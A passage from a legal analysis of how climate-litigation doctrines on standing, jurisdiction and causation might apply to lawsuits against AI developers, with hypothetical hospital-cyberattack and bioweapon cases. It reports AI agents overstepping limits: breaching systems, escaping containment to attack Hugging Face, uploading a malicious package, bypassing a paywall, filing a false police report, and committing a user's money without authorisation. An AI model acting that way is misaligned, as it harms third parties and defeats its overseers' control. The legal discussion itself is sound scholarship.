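An injunction would be harder to get, because a federal plaintiff needs standing for each remedy. In *City of Los Angeles v. Lyons* (1983), police officers choked a driver during a traffic stop. The Supreme Court held that he could not seek an injunction against chokeholds because he had not shown that the police were likely to choke him again. For the same reason, a hospital that wanted a federal court to order better containment would need evidence that the developer's agents were likely to attack it again.

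### Why plaintiffs prefer state courts

Article III does not bind state courts. Some states have adopted similar tests, but others are more flexible, and the California constitution has no equivalent clause. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that four nonprofits seeking to halt frontier AI development sued five companies in a California state court.

Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens by alleging that AI agents gained access to an Australian government healthcare database, tried to hack a University of New Mexico library and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. None of these organizations is a plaintiff, which would be a serious weakness in federal court. Even in California, the Unfair Competition Law requires private plaintiffs, such as the nonprofits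 bringing this case, to show that they themselves lost money or property.

Defendants sued in state court often try to move the case to federal court. They must then show that the federal court has jurisdiction, and if the plaintiff lacks federal standing, the judge must send the case back. A developer that wanted a federal judge would therefore have to argue that the people suing it had suffered a real injury.

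The oil companies in the Boulder case face a similar difficulty at the Supreme Court. They want the justices to rule before trial that federal law bars the suit. When the justices took the case, *Suncor Energy, Inc. v. Commissioners of Boulder County* (2026), they also asked whether the Court has jurisdiction, a question the companies had not raised. According to Beveridge & Diamond's *Climate Change and State Authority* (2026), Boulder had argued that it could not have brought its own case in federal court.

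Legal Planet's *Guide to Suncor Energy v. County Commissioners of Boulder County* (2026) explains that the Supreme Court may be unable to review the Colorado ruling if Boulder would have lacked federal standing. The companies could instead try to show that the ruling had injured them. Drugmand's *Big Oil And Boulder, Colorado Face Off At US Supreme Court* (2026) reports that their lawyer acknowledged at the 5 October hearing that their only harm so far was the cost of continuing to defend the case. Justice Sotomayor did not seem sympathetic, and Justice Thomas also raised jurisdiction.

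If the justices dismiss the appeal for this reason, Boulder's case will continue in Colorado. Plaintiffs suing AI developers in state courts would also benefit, because a developer that lost an early ruling would find it harder to get Supreme Court review before trial. This protection would be temporary, because under *ASARCO v. Kadish* (1989), a final state judgment against a defendant can be the injury that lets it appeal to the Supreme Court, even if the original plaintiff lacked federal standing.

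### What attorneys general can do

A state attorney general can sue on behalf of the public without having been injured. In its complaint against OpenAI, the Florida Attorney General's office relies on its authority to enforce consumer law and common-law claims in the public interest. But a private plaintiff suing for public nuisance usually needs an injury different in kind from the general public's.

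Attorneys general can usually demand documents before filing a suit, but a private plaintiff who suspects that a company skipped a test normally has to defeat a motion to dismiss before seeing the company's records. Many statutes, including California's SB 53, also let attorneys general seek civil penalties.

States have long been able to sue over harm to their people and territory. In *Georgia v. Tennessee Copper Co.* (1907), Georgia sued to stop air pollution from across its border. The state owned little of the affected land, but Justice Holmes wrote that it had an interest "in all the earth and air within its domain". A state could make a similar argument about an AI agent that disrupted hospitals or water supplies across its territory.

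In Case B, an attorney general is the plaintiff most likely to have standing. A state court would probably not require proof of which resident would die, though the attorney general would still have to prove that the danger justified an order. Suing in federal court would be riskier, because Massachusetts was already losing coastline when it sued, and special solicitude for states has lost support on the Supreme Court. In 2023 Justice Gorsuch, joined by two colleagues, suggested that lower courts should leave the idea "on the shelf".

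Residents cannot make an attorney general sue. Most attorneys general are elected politicians with limited budgets, and one who does sue may settle for a payment and a promise of better warnings even if the residents wanted a safeguard.

### Dutch foundations and associations

Dutch law gives private organisations a role closer to an attorney general's. Under Article 3:305a of the Civil Code, a foundation or association can sue to protect other people's interests if those interests are similar enough to combine in one case and protecting them is among the purposes in its articles of association. Urgenda used this provision to sue on behalf of people living in the Netherlands.

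The district court applied the article's limits in the 2021 Shell case. The court allowed Milieudefensie and several other organisations to represent current and future residents of the Netherlands, but not the whole world's population, because people's interests vary too much between countries. It also turned away ActionAid, which mainly works for people in developing countries, and more than 17,000 individual co-plaintiffs, who had no interest beyond the one the organisations were already defending.

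Since 2020, a Dutch law known as the WAMCA has let organisations claim damages for a whole group, but it also imposes stricter rules on them. An organisation must represent enough of the people affected, have proper supervision and funding, and try to negotiate before suing. The claim must have a sufficiently close connection with the Netherlands. A court can relax some of the governance rules for a group that sues for an idealistic purpose and does not seek damages.

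A foundation set up to protect people in the Netherlands from dangerous AI could probably meet these requirements in Case B. All those people have the same interest in the safeguards, and the foundation would be asking for a court order rather than money. In Case A, the hospital would sue in its own name. A foundation would be useful if the agent had disabled hundreds of small clinics, none of which could afford to sue alone.

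The EU's 2020 directive on representative actions gives consumer organisations another route. Designated organisations can seek injunctions against businesses whose breaches of listed EU laws, including the AI Act, harm or may harm consumers' collective interests. They need not prove that anyone has suffered a loss. This route might suit Case B if the developer had failed to assess a systemic risk as the AI Act requires, though the developer could object that the victims of an attack would be bystanders and not its consumers.

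### KlimaSeniorinnen and the TotalEnergies case

The European Court of Human Rights is stricter, because applicants must normally be victims of the violation they complain about and cannot sue purely in the public interest. In *KlimaSeniorinnen*, four women argued that heatwaves endangered them because of their age and health. The judges held that individuals complaining about climate change must show both intense exposure to its effects and a pressing need for personal protection. This threshold is especially high, and none of the four women met it.

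The association did not have to show that any particular member would have met that threshold. It had to be lawfully established, include defending people's rights against climate change among its purposes, and be genuinely able to represent those affected. The judges justified this by the special features of climate change, including the burden it places on future generations.

AI claimants might not get the same treatment. In *Cannavacciuolo v. Italy* (2025), a case about toxic waste that criminals had dumped and burned near Naples, the Strasbourg judges declined to extend the climate rule to the associations, but they did admit individuals who lived in municipalities that the authorities had listed as affected. Residents in Case B could argue that AI risk resembles climate change because it is global and could affect future generations. Their government would cite the Italian case. If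 the judges agreed with the government, the association would lack standing, and the individuals would have no list of affected places to rely on.

In Case A, a patient injured when the network failed would be a victim in the ordinary sense, but she would first have to try domestic remedies.

French courts have also considered who is affected enough to sue. Several NGOs and municipalities sued TotalEnergies under the Duty of Vigilance Law, which requires large French companies to plan for serious risks to people and the environment. In July 2023 a judge rejected the case, partly because the alleged damage affected the whole world and not the claimants' territory in particular. The Paris Court of Appeal reversed that ruling in June 2024. According to Columbia Law School's *Recognizing Scope 3, Reserving the Remedy* (2026), the appeal court allowed four NGOs to sue because of their environmental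 purposes. It also allowed the City of Paris to sue because the city had shown it was particularly vulnerable to climate change, but refused the other municipalities because they had not shown a specific interest based on effects on their own territory.

That law covers companies with a registered office in France and thousands of employees, so it does not apply to the American parent companies. But the reasoning about cities would apply to AI cases. If an AI agent disabled a city's hospitals, the city could point to an effect on its own territory. In Case B, every city could describe the same general danger, and most would probably fail for the reason the smaller French municipalities did.

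### Who is specially affected by AI

Climate plaintiffs can often show that they are more exposed than other people. Maps show which land rising seas will flood, and records of past heatwaves show that older women are especially likely to die in them. Nobody has comparable records of mass-casualty attacks that criminals planned with an AI model. People in large cities or with weak immune systems might be in more danger from an engineered virus, but that description covers millions of people and depends on guesses about the attacker's target and the virus.

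Hospitals threatened by cyberattacks would make better plaintiffs. They depend on computers and often run old software, and patients can die when a network fails. A hospital that bought better security merely because it feared an attack would have the same problem as the plaintiffs in *Clapper*. If its logs showed a developer's agents repeatedly probing its network, it would be more like the farmers in *Monsanto v. Geertson Seed Farms* (2010), who feared that genetically modified alfalfa would contaminate their crops. Bees could carry pollen from nearby fields, so the farmers had to test their crops to reassure customers. The Supreme Court accepted the cost of testing as an injury because the risk of contamination was substantial.

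Operators of systems that AI agents have already entered are in an even stronger position. Hugging Face, which OpenAI's escaped agents breached in July 2026, could probably have shown the injury that federal standing requires, even if its only loss was the cost of investigating and repairing the breach. A failed attack might take up only a few hours of staff time, but even a small financial loss can be enough for standing. As in Case A, a federal court would consider an injunction only if these operators had evidence that the agents were likely to return.

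States and cities can be operators too. The nonprofits allege in their complaint that an AI agent bypassed a paywall to reach Georgia's vote-count data. Government bodies that run hospitals, police systems and emergency services can sue over their own losses as well as the public's. For a cyberattack, they are probably the closest counterpart to Massachusetts and its coastline. No such counterpart exists yet for a biological attack, so the residents in Case B depend more than climate plaintiffs do on attorneys general and on laws that let associations sue.

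### Whether a European court could hear a claim against an American developer

A claimant with standing in Europe must also find a court with jurisdiction over the developer. EU rules let people sue a company in the member state where it is based or, in tort cases, where the harmful event occurred or may occur. For companies based outside the EU, each country mostly applies its own rules. The Dutch rule, like the EU rule, covers harmful events that have occurred or may occur in the Netherlands.

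If the hospital in Case A were in Rotterdam, a Dutch court would probably have jurisdiction over an American developer. In Case B, the claimants would rely on the words "may occur". The developer would reply that an attack somewhere in the world has no particular connection with the Netherlands. A foundation representing Dutch residents could reasonably answer that it is complaining only about the danger to them. No court has decided whether such a small and widely spread risk is enough for jurisdiction.

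Claimants could also sue a developer's European subsidiary. Several American developers have one in Ireland. Jurisdiction would be easier to establish, but a subsidiary that handles sales and customer contracts may have no control over how its parent trains or tests models.

The European Court of Human Rights offers no way around these limits, because people can bring complaints there only against states, and generally only against their own. On the day it decided *KlimaSeniorinnen*, the court rejected a case that six young Portuguese people had brought against Portugal and 32 other countries. It held that the other 32 had no jurisdiction over the applicants, even though emissions from those countries affected Portugal. A French resident therefore could not use the court to make Ireland regulate a developer's Irish subsidiary.

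A developer in California might not comply with a European court's injunction. American courts often enforce foreign judgments for money but are much less willing to enforce foreign injunctions. A Dutch court can impose a penalty for each day the company disobeys and let the claimant collect it from the company's assets in Europe. But the developer might then withdraw the model from Europe, which would do little to protect Europeans from an attacker who used it elsewhere.

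## Proving that a particular developer caused the harm

A claimant who persuades a court to hear the case must still prove that the developer's carelessness caused the harm. Under the ordinary but-for test, the claimant must show that the harm would probably not have happened if the developer had taken care. The hospital in Case A can do this largely with the developer's own logs. Causation is much harder to prove in Case B. Suppose the developer released its model without the safeguards, and two years later someone carried out the kind of attack the residents had feared. On the residents' own figures, the attack would probably have happened even without the model.

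In suits over toxic substances, lawyers distinguish general causation, which means that a hazard can cause this type of harm, as asbestos can cause cancer, from specific causation, which means that it caused this plaintiff's harm. Climate plaintiffs can prove general causation with the IPCC's reports, so researchers who want to help them have concentrated on specific causation.

### From a company's emissions to a particular loss

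One way to prove that a company's emissions caused a loss is to show that the company is responsible for a share of the world's emissions, that those emissions raised the global temperature by some amount, that the warming made a heatwave or flood worse, and that the heatwave or flood caused the loss.

The data for the first link usually come from Carbon Majors, a database maintained by the think tank InfluenceMap. Researchers multiply the amount of oil, gas, coal and cement that each company produced by a standard figure for the carbon each product releases. Nearly 90% of the total is Scope 3 emissions, from customers burning the fuel. According to the database, 178 producers account for 70% of all carbon dioxide from fossil fuels and cement since 1750, and Chevron's share is about 3%. A German court accepted evidence of this kind in *Lliuya v RWE*, although the claimant lost.

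Callahan and Mankin (*Carbon majors and the scientific case for climate liability*, 2025) estimated the other links for extreme heat. They ran a simplified climate model about 1,000 times with all the world's emissions, and then again without one company's. For Chevron, the difference in 2020 was about 0.025°C, out of more than 1°C of total warming. They then used 80 simulations from larger climate models to estimate how much this difference had heated the five hottest days of the year in each region. Finally, they applied a statistical relationship between extreme heat and economic growth, under which hot regions lose much more than temperate ones. By this method, Chevron's emissions cost the world economy $1.98 trillion between 1991 and 2020, with a 90% range of $0.79 trillion to $3.57 trillion.

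Removing one company from the simulation closely follows the but-for test, and Callahan and Mankin conclude that the scientific case for climate liability is settled. Their results are less precise for the single events that most plaintiffs sue over. They estimate that Chevron's emissions added $3 billion to the losses from the 2003 heatwave in France, but the range runs from $50 million to $7 billion. For the 2010 heatwave in Russia, the range includes a small economic gain. A farmer who lost a crop would also have to prove his own loss, because the method estimates average effects on whole regions.

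Some of the inputs are legal choices, such as the start date. For a company responsible for 5% of global emissions, the heat losses come to $4.2 trillion if the count starts in 1850, but $2.5 trillion if it starts in 1990, around the time a scientific consensus on climate change had formed. A court applying negligence law would have to pick a date, since a company can't have been careless about a danger nobody could have known about.

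Courts have yet to award damages based on this research. According to Insurance Journal's *Scientists Tally Oil Majors’ Climate Damage With Eye to Legal Liability* (2025), some climate suits had succeeded by May 2025, but none had produced liability damages.

AI claimants could also split causation into separate links, but the last links differ from those for heat damage. Heat damage comes in degrees, so each company's emissions add to the loss, and a court can in principle hold each company liable for its share. A terrorist attack either happens or does not, so someone who blames a developer for one usually has to argue about probabilities.

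### The probability of causation

If researchers know how much a defendant's conduct raised the chance of an event, they can estimate the chance that the conduct caused an event that has since occurred:

probability of causation = (p1 − p0) / p1

where p1 is the probability of the event with the defendant's conduct and p0 is the probability without it. If global warming has tripled the risk of a flood, then p1 is three times p0, and the chance that warming caused a given flood is two-thirds.

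Quilcaille, Gudmundsson and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic attribution of heatwaves to the emissions of carbon majors*, estimated such probabilities for 213 heatwaves between 2000 and 2023. Climate change made a heatwave in India in May 2006 only 22% more likely, which gives a probability of causation of 18%. For the American part of the 2021 Pacific Northwest heatwave, their central estimate is that climate change made it more than 10,000 times as likely. The low end of their range is seven times as likely, which still gives a probability of 86%. They estimate that climate change made 55 of the 213 heatwaves more than 10,000 times as likely, with a 95% range of 7 to 158 heatwaves.

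They found that even the smallest producer in their data, the coal company Elgaugol, had made 16 heatwaves at least 10,000 times more likely than before industrialisation. This is weaker proof of causation than it seems, because the comparison is with a climate in which those heatwaves were almost impossible.

In an invented example, a heatwave once had a yearly chance of 1 in 100 million and now has a chance of 1%. Without one small producer, the chance today would be 0.99%. The producer has therefore added 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance, which is 10,000 times the original risk. However, the but-for test compares today's world with the same world minus that producer, so the probability of causation is (1% − 0.99%) / 1%, or 1%. The producer's lawyer would also point out, as Scientific American does, that uncertainty about individual companies remains high in many cases because the most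 extreme heatwaves are rare.

In Case B, the model raises the annual chance of an attack from 0.10% to 0.14%. If an attack then happens and nobody can tell whether the attacker used the model, the probability that the model caused it is

(0.14 − 0.10) / 0.14 = 0.29, or about 29%.

The families would therefore lose under the usual standard, which requires them to prove that the model more likely than not caused the harm. For that probability to pass 50%, the model would have to more than double the risk, to above 0.20%. American courts have used this threshold in drug cases. *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1995) concerned whether a morning-sickness drug had caused birth defects. The Ninth Circuit held that statistical studies could prove causation by themselves only if they showed that the drug had more than doubled the risk.

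The answer depends heavily on figures that nobody can measure well, and experts who disagreed by a few hundredths of a percentage point could give the jury opposite answers. If the risk without the model were 0.06% instead of 0.10%, there would be a 57% probability that the same model caused the attack, and the families would win on this point.

Now suppose that five developers each release a model that adds 0.04 percentage points, so that the total risk is 0.30%. The five models account for two-thirds of the risk, so AI probably caused the attack. But the probability that any particular developer's model caused it is only 13%, so under the ordinary test none of the developers would pay anything.

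The formula also leaves out attacks that a model makes worse. If a terrorist would have killed 100 people without a model's help but killed 1,000 with it, the developer could be a but-for cause of the additional 900 deaths, even though it did not cause the attack.

### What logs can prove

A claimant who can trace the harm directly needs none of these statistics. Four incidents in 2026 show how this could work. Anthropic reviewed transcripts of its tests and found that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). In September it reported a fourth case in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. Testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them. In one incident, Claude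 Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

If one of these organisations sued, it could match the commands in the transcripts to its own server records to prove which model had entered, when, and what it had done there. The transcripts also include what testers had told the model, which would help a jury decide who had made a mistake. Climate plaintiffs have no comparable evidence, because a molecule of carbon dioxide can't be traced to whoever produced it.

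The organisation would also have to prove that the developer's breach, and not just its model, caused the intrusion. This is easy here if the breach is the misconfiguration, since the model couldn't have reached anyone without the connection. It would be harder if the only alleged breach were a skipped safety test, because the organisation would have to show that the test would have revealed the problem and that the developer would have acted on it. Ramakrishnan notes that Weil treats this difficulty as another reason for strict liability, because outsiders cannot trace a failure through a model's inner workings.

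A developer's search of its own logs can miss an incident. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Anthropic's first search, which covered 141,000 transcripts, missed the fourth incident. The company then searched 481 million transcripts and found no further incidents. It used an AI agent for the first search, so a victim relying on that search would have depended on one AI system to detect what another had done.

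The developer also controls the evidence. A claimant can demand the logs once a suit is under way, and if a company destroyed records it had a duty to keep, a judge can tell jurors to assume the records were unfavourable to it. But a victim who does not know that an AI agent was involved has no reason to sue the developer. Anthropic has signed an agreement giving METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, wide access to its transcripts and staff for an independent investigation. This access is useful for victims, but Anthropic granted it voluntarily.

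When a user and an agent worked together, logs can help a court divide the blame. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, describes a man who asked an agent to get him a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs for a sponsorship. Yao proposes that courts use the log to find the point at which the agent departed from the task the user had authorised, which is fairly clear in this example.

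Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Fluid Agency in AI Systems*, doubt that courts can reliably establish causation. They argue that the human's and the AI's contributions are often impossible to separate, and would replace the causation inquiry with strict or no-fault compensation schemes. Their argument is strongest for a long collaboration in which the human and the AI kept responding to each other. It matters much less to the hospital in Case A, because the user and the developer are the same company. Even a no-fault scheme for AI injuries would need some evidence that AI was involved, or it would have to pay for every cyberattack.

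Logs cannot show what a person would have done without the model. In *Raine*, the chat records show what ChatGPT told Adam Raine, but OpenAI says that he had a pre-existing mental illness. A jury will have to infer from the rest of his life whether he would have killed himself anyway.

Ramakrishnan observes that the causation requirement also rewards developers for the riskier kind of release, which is publishing a model's weights. A developer may have logs of a criminal's use of its own service, but it has none if he downloads the weights and runs the model on his own computer. Ramakrishnan thinks negligence law partly offsets this incentive, because a jury may find the riskier release careless. But a careless developer pays nothing if the victim cannot prove which model the criminal used, so the offset is weak unless courts also relax the rules on causation.

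### When the model only made a crime easier

When a model gives someone information, even a complete record of their exchanges may leave causation in doubt. In January 2025 a man blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside a hotel in Las Vegas. Police found that he had asked ChatGPT about explosives, and OpenAI said the model had given him information already available on the internet, along with warnings. The records proved that he had used ChatGPT, but they did not settle whether he could have carried out the attack without it.

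Researchers use "uplift" to mean the extra ability a person gains from using an AI model. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) tested for uplift in a real laboratory. The study randomly assigned 153 novices to use either AI models or only the internet for a series of tasks modelled on the work of producing a virus. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group. The difference was not statistically significant.

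The trial does not prove that the developer's model makes no difference, although the developer would present it that way. So few people in either group finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. When the researchers pooled the results for individual tasks, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Putting 1.4 into the formula gives a 29% probability of causation, the same as in Case B. The top of the range gives 62%, while at the bottom the models would have made success less likely, so either side could find an honest expert to support its case.

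The trial also tested models from mid-2025, which are much weaker than those on sale now, and a real attacker might have some scientific training. Developers could improve the evidence on general causation (whether a model can give dangerous help at all) by repeating the trial with each new model and with more skilled participants. No experiment can measure how often people with access to a model go on to commit mass murder, so estimates like those in Case B will still rest partly on judgment.

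### When courts relax the but-for test

Judges have sometimes excused victims from proving exactly who hurt them. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired towards their companion at the same time, and a pellet hit him in the eye, but he could not tell whose gun it came from. The California Supreme Court held both hunters liable unless one could prove that he had not fired that pellet, because otherwise both careless hunters could avoid liability and leave the victim without compensation.

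This rule would fit a case in which an attacker had certainly used one of two models, both developers had carelessly left out the same safeguard, and the evidence could not show which model the attacker used. It does not fit Case B. Both hunters had been careless and one of them had definitely caused the injury, but the attacker in Case B may not have used a model at all, and the developer's rivals may have taken reasonable care.

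*Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980) concerned DES, a drug that women had taken while pregnant. Some of their daughters developed cancer years later. About 200 companies had made the drug to the same formula, and by then most daughters could not find out which company had supplied their mothers. The California Supreme Court let them sue companies that together had a substantial share of the market, and made each company pay in proportion to its share.

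Climate plaintiffs favor the market-share liability used in *Sindell* because a tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect whoever emits it. Callahan and Mankin point out that some jurisdictions have limited this form of liability and courts may be reluctant to extend it, but the shares are at least easy to calculate. AI models have no common unit. Suppose one developer has 60% of all users and blocks 99% of dangerous requests, while another has 5% of users and blocks none. If dangerous requests are spread evenly among users, the smaller developer answers about eight times as many of them. Its market share would greatly understate its share of the risk, and computing power would be no better a measure.

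A deeper problem with using *Sindell* is that the families in Case B would have to prove that AI played a part in the harm before a court could divide liability among developers. The daughters in *Sindell* could already prove that DES had caused their cancer, and the only thing they couldn't prove was which company had made it.

English courts have gone further. In *Fairchild v Glenhaven* (2002), the House of Lords considered workers who had breathed asbestos dust at several jobs and developed mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining around the lungs. Science could not show which employer's dust had caused a given tumour. The judges held each employer liable because it had materially increased the risk. In *Sienkiewicz v Greif* (2011), the UK Supreme Court applied this rule to a factory that had raised an office worker's risk by only 18% over the background risk from ordinary air. The formula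 gives a 15% probability that the factory caused her illness, about half the figure in Case B.

An English lawyer for the families would cite that case, and the developer would cite *Wilsher v Essex* (1988), in which a hospital gave a premature baby too much oxygen and he lost most of his sight. Excess oxygen was one of five possible causes, and the House of Lords refused to hold the hospital liable merely because it had added another risk. Judges have since tended to limit the *Fairchild* rule to cases where every possible cause works in the same way, as asbestos fibres do. An attacker might have learned from a textbook, a skilled accomplice, a rival's model or the defendant's model. I expect most judges would treat these as different causes and follow *Wilsher*.

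Some American decisions are more favorable to AI claimants. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), doctors mistakenly told a woman to take double the maximum dose of a drug, and she developed a fatal lung disease. Judge Guido Calabresi reasoned that if an act is careless because it raises the chance of a particular kind of accident, and that kind of accident then happens, a jury may infer that the carelessness caused it. Ramakrishnan expects courts to be similarly lenient with AI claimants, particularly when the evidence of carelessness is strong.

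*Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970), which Ramakrishnan also cites, may be the better model. A father and his young son drowned in a hotel pool that had neither a lifeguard nor a sign warning that there was none, though the law required one or the other. Nobody saw what happened. The California Supreme Court made the hotel prove that its failure had not caused the deaths, partly because a lifeguard would have been a witness. A developer that fails to monitor dangerous use, or carelessly keeps no records of it, similarly removes both a protection and the evidence of what went wrong. Shifting the burden of proof to that developer would be fair and would give it a reason to keep good logs. The rule would help less if the developer kept proper records but they did not settle the question.

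Another solution is to make the developer pay in proportion to the probability that it caused the harm. The attack in Case B caused a loss of $100 billion, so a developer with a 29% probability of having caused it would owe about $29 billion. Since the yearly chance of an attack is 0.14%, the developer would expect to pay $40 million a year, compared with nothing under the ordinary test. That $40 million equals the expected harm its model adds each year.

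This approach is economically attractive, at least for a company rich enough to pay. But courts would routinely make companies pay for disasters they probably did not cause, based on estimates that experts cannot agree on. American courts use a version of the idea in some medical cases where a doctor's mistake reduced a patient's chance of recovery, but in those cases they have good records of how patients with a given disease fare. For AI-assisted attacks, a legislature would be better placed than a judge to make such a rule.

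### The argument that someone else would have supplied it

Callahan and Mankin hold the global oil trade constant when they remove a company from their simulation, so their method does not rebut Shell's argument, which the Dutch appeal court accepted, that other suppliers would replace any fuel it stopped selling. An AI developer could similarly argue that the attacker would have used a rival's model.

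Substitution by a rival's model raises p0, the risk without the defendant's model. If a rival would have released an equally dangerous model on the same day, p0 would be 0.14%, the same as the risk with the defendant's model, and the probability of causation would fall from 29% to zero. If the rival's model would have added only half as much risk, p0 would be 0.12% and the probability of causation 14%.

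The developer should have to prove these assumptions. A rival's model would have to be about as capable, no better protected and available to the attacker at the right time. If the rival was six months behind, the developer still exposed the public to half a year of added risk, or about two chances in 10,000. Partial substitution is the more realistic assumption, as in oil markets. When one oil producer sells less, the price rises, so customers replace some of the missing oil and go without the rest.

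If two people carelessly start separate fires that merge and burn down a house, American courts generally hold both liable, even though either fire would have been enough. A person who actually does the harm also usually cannot escape liability by showing that someone else would have done it later. By this reasoning, if logs show that an attacker used the defendant's model to design a weapon, it should not matter much that he could have used another model instead.

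The developer has a stronger argument if its only fault was to leave out a filter. It can say that an attacker who met a refusal would soon have got the same answer from a rival's service. The claimant has to prove that the filter would have prevented the harm, and the evidence in a particular case might settle the question. For example, evidence that the attacker had already tried two other models without success would help the claimant a great deal.

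In *Urgenda*, the Dutch Supreme Court objected that such a defence would let everyone avoid responsibility by pointing to everyone else. The same objection applies to careless AI developers, whose excuse would grow stronger the more careless developers there were. The argument that a rival would have done the same still matters when someone asks a court to stop a release, because an order against one company may achieve little if its rivals carry on. It has almost no force in Case A, since no rival's agent was going to disable that hospital's network that day.

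### When a criminal used the model

Developers will also argue that the attacker's decision to commit a crime breaks the chain of causation. Courts now tend to accept that defence only if the crime was unforeseeable.

The defense that a criminal's act broke the chain of causation is weakest when the omitted precaution was meant to stop criminals. Ramakrishnan cites section 449 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, under which a criminal act does not free the defendant from liability if the likelihood of that act is what made the defendant careless. For example, a locksmith who leaves a customer's door open cannot avoid liability by blaming the burglar. By the same reasoning, a developer that carelessly omits a filter against requests for biological weapons should not escape liability because the person who made such a request was a criminal.

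Developers' own reports make foreseeability easier to prove. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in areas including cyberattacks, fraud and biological misuse. A claimant could use such a report to show that the company knew what people were trying to do with its models. The company could use the same report to show that it was watching for misuse and acting on it, which bears on whether it was careless.

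The most useful precedent Ramakrishnan cites is *United States v. Stevens* (2008), which arose from the 2001 anthrax attacks. Someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to American media companies and politicians, killing five people, including Robert Stevens, a photo editor in Florida. His widow alleged that the spores came from a government laboratory with poor security. The Florida Supreme Court held that a laboratory working with such material owes the public a duty to guard against its theft and misuse. If a criminal stole a powerful model's weights from a poorly protected server and used the model to help kill people, the victims' families could make almost the same argument.

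Plaintiffs would have more difficulty if the attacker were an ordinary customer. A laboratory should not let strangers take anthrax home, but a developer sells access to the public, and nearly all of its customers use the model lawfully. A court would want evidence of a specific failure, such as taking no action after repeated requests from one account for help with a pathogen.

A developer that loses this argument may still pay only part of the damages. In California, a jury divides the fault among everyone responsible, including a criminal who has no money. The developer can be liable for all of a victim's medical bills and lost earnings, but it pays only its percentage of the damages for losses such as pain or the death of a parent. If the jury put 90% of the fault on the attacker and 10% on the developer, a child who lost her mother could collect from the developer only a tenth of the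 damages for that loss.

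## Suing before harm occurs, and how AI risk differs from emissions

Rules on causation help the families in Case B only after an attack has killed people, but the residents want a court to act sooner. A Peruvian homeowner similarly asked German judges to make the energy company RWE help pay for protection against a possible flood. He won almost every point of law but lost because the judges found the flood too unlikely.

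### Lliuya v RWE

Saúl Luciano Lliuya, a farmer and mountain guide, co-owns a house in the city of Huaraz, below a glacial lake called Palcacocha. In 1941 the lake broke through its natural dam, and the flood killed several thousand people. The lake grew from about 4 million cubic metres in 2003 to more than 17 million in 2009, and the authorities declared an emergency.

Lliuya sued RWE in 2015 for a share of the cost of protecting his house equal to the company's share of the world's industrial carbon dioxide emissions. He first put that share at 0.47%, then lowered it to 0.38% at the final hearing in March 2025. Columbia Law School's *What Lliuya v. RWE Means for Climate Change Loss and Damage Claims* explains that RWE's share of the global total had fallen in the meantime, and values the claim at roughly €17,000.

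He relied on section 1004 of the German Civil Code, which lets owners demand that anyone interfering with their property stop. An owner who deals with the danger himself can claim back the cost without proving that anyone was careless. The judges therefore never had to decide whether RWE had breached a duty of care, as Cornerstone Barristers' *Principle of Corporate Climate Responsibility for Climate Damages Established* points out.

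The trial court dismissed the claim in 2016, reasoning that the flood risk would remain even if RWE had emitted nothing. The regional appeal court, Oberlandesgericht Hamm (2025), disagreed. It reasoned that if Lliuya's account was true, every fraction of a degree melted more ice, so the danger would have been smaller without RWE's emissions.

RWE objected that its share of emissions was too small to matter. The judges compared it with the shares of other emitters, none of which exceeded 3.6%, and noted that RWE ranked 23rd on a list of 81. An ordinary German emits about 10 tonnes a year and RWE emits 164 million, so the ruling would not let everyone sue everyone else. The judges also held that a large energy company could have foreseen the danger by the mid-1960s. RWE's official permits were not a defence, because they did not oblige Lliuya to tolerate a threat to his house.

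Section 1004 covers a future harm only if the threat is concrete. The judges considered only the next 30 years, partly because nobody could seriously forecast the lake's condition beyond that. Two court-appointed experts calculated that a wave large enough to reach the house would occur about once in 3,000 years, or a chance of about 1% over 30 years. Even then, the water at the house would be at most 20 centimetres deep and would not endanger the building.

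The judges found 1% too low and did not say what figure would have been enough. Lliuya's side wanted to multiply the risk by two to four to allow for climate change. The judges replied that the result would still be below 5%, which they also considered too low.

In *Success Without Victory* (Verfassungsblog, 2025), Grimm and Schirmer criticise the 1% figure for leaving out rockfalls and for projecting past avalanches into the future, although the IPCC expects such events to become more common. The judges did consider rockfalls, however. Using the method of Lliuya's own expert with corrected data, the court's experts estimated a 5.6% chance of a very large rockfall at the lake over 30 years, and a much lower chance that it would flood his house.

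Better data might have changed the estimate. The court's experts wanted to drill into the slopes to look for permafrost, but they lacked a permit and drilling would have been expensive. Because Lliuya had the burden of proof, the missing data counted against him. Someone suing an AI developer would face the same problem if the developer had never run the test that would show how dangerous its model was.

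RWE (2025) announced that campaigners had failed to create a precedent, while Germanwatch's *Groundbreaking climate ruling against RWE* (2025) celebrated the Hamm court's acceptance that large emitters can be liable. Morgan Lewis' *A German Court Goes Green* (2025) notes that the passages on liability do not bind other courts. German courts often follow such reasoning anyway, and Schirmer's *Climate Liability after Lliuya v RWE* (2025) argues that a duty of care for major emitters fits established tort law. But Germany's highest civil court has since ruled for BMW and Mercedes-Benz in climate cases against them, so a claimant would be unwise to rely on the Hamm judgment alone.

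### Case B under the German test

At 0.14% a year, the chance of at least one attack over 30 years is about 4.1%. Without the model it would be about 3.0%, so the model adds about 1.2 percentage points. The 4.1% chance is four times the risk to Lliuya's house but still below the 5% that the Hamm judges considered too low.

The residents would answer that they fear for their lives, whereas Lliuya's claim was mainly about property. The judges said that the more important the threatened interest, the lower the probability of harm a claimant must show. They used this point to distinguish earlier cases in which much smaller risks had been enough.

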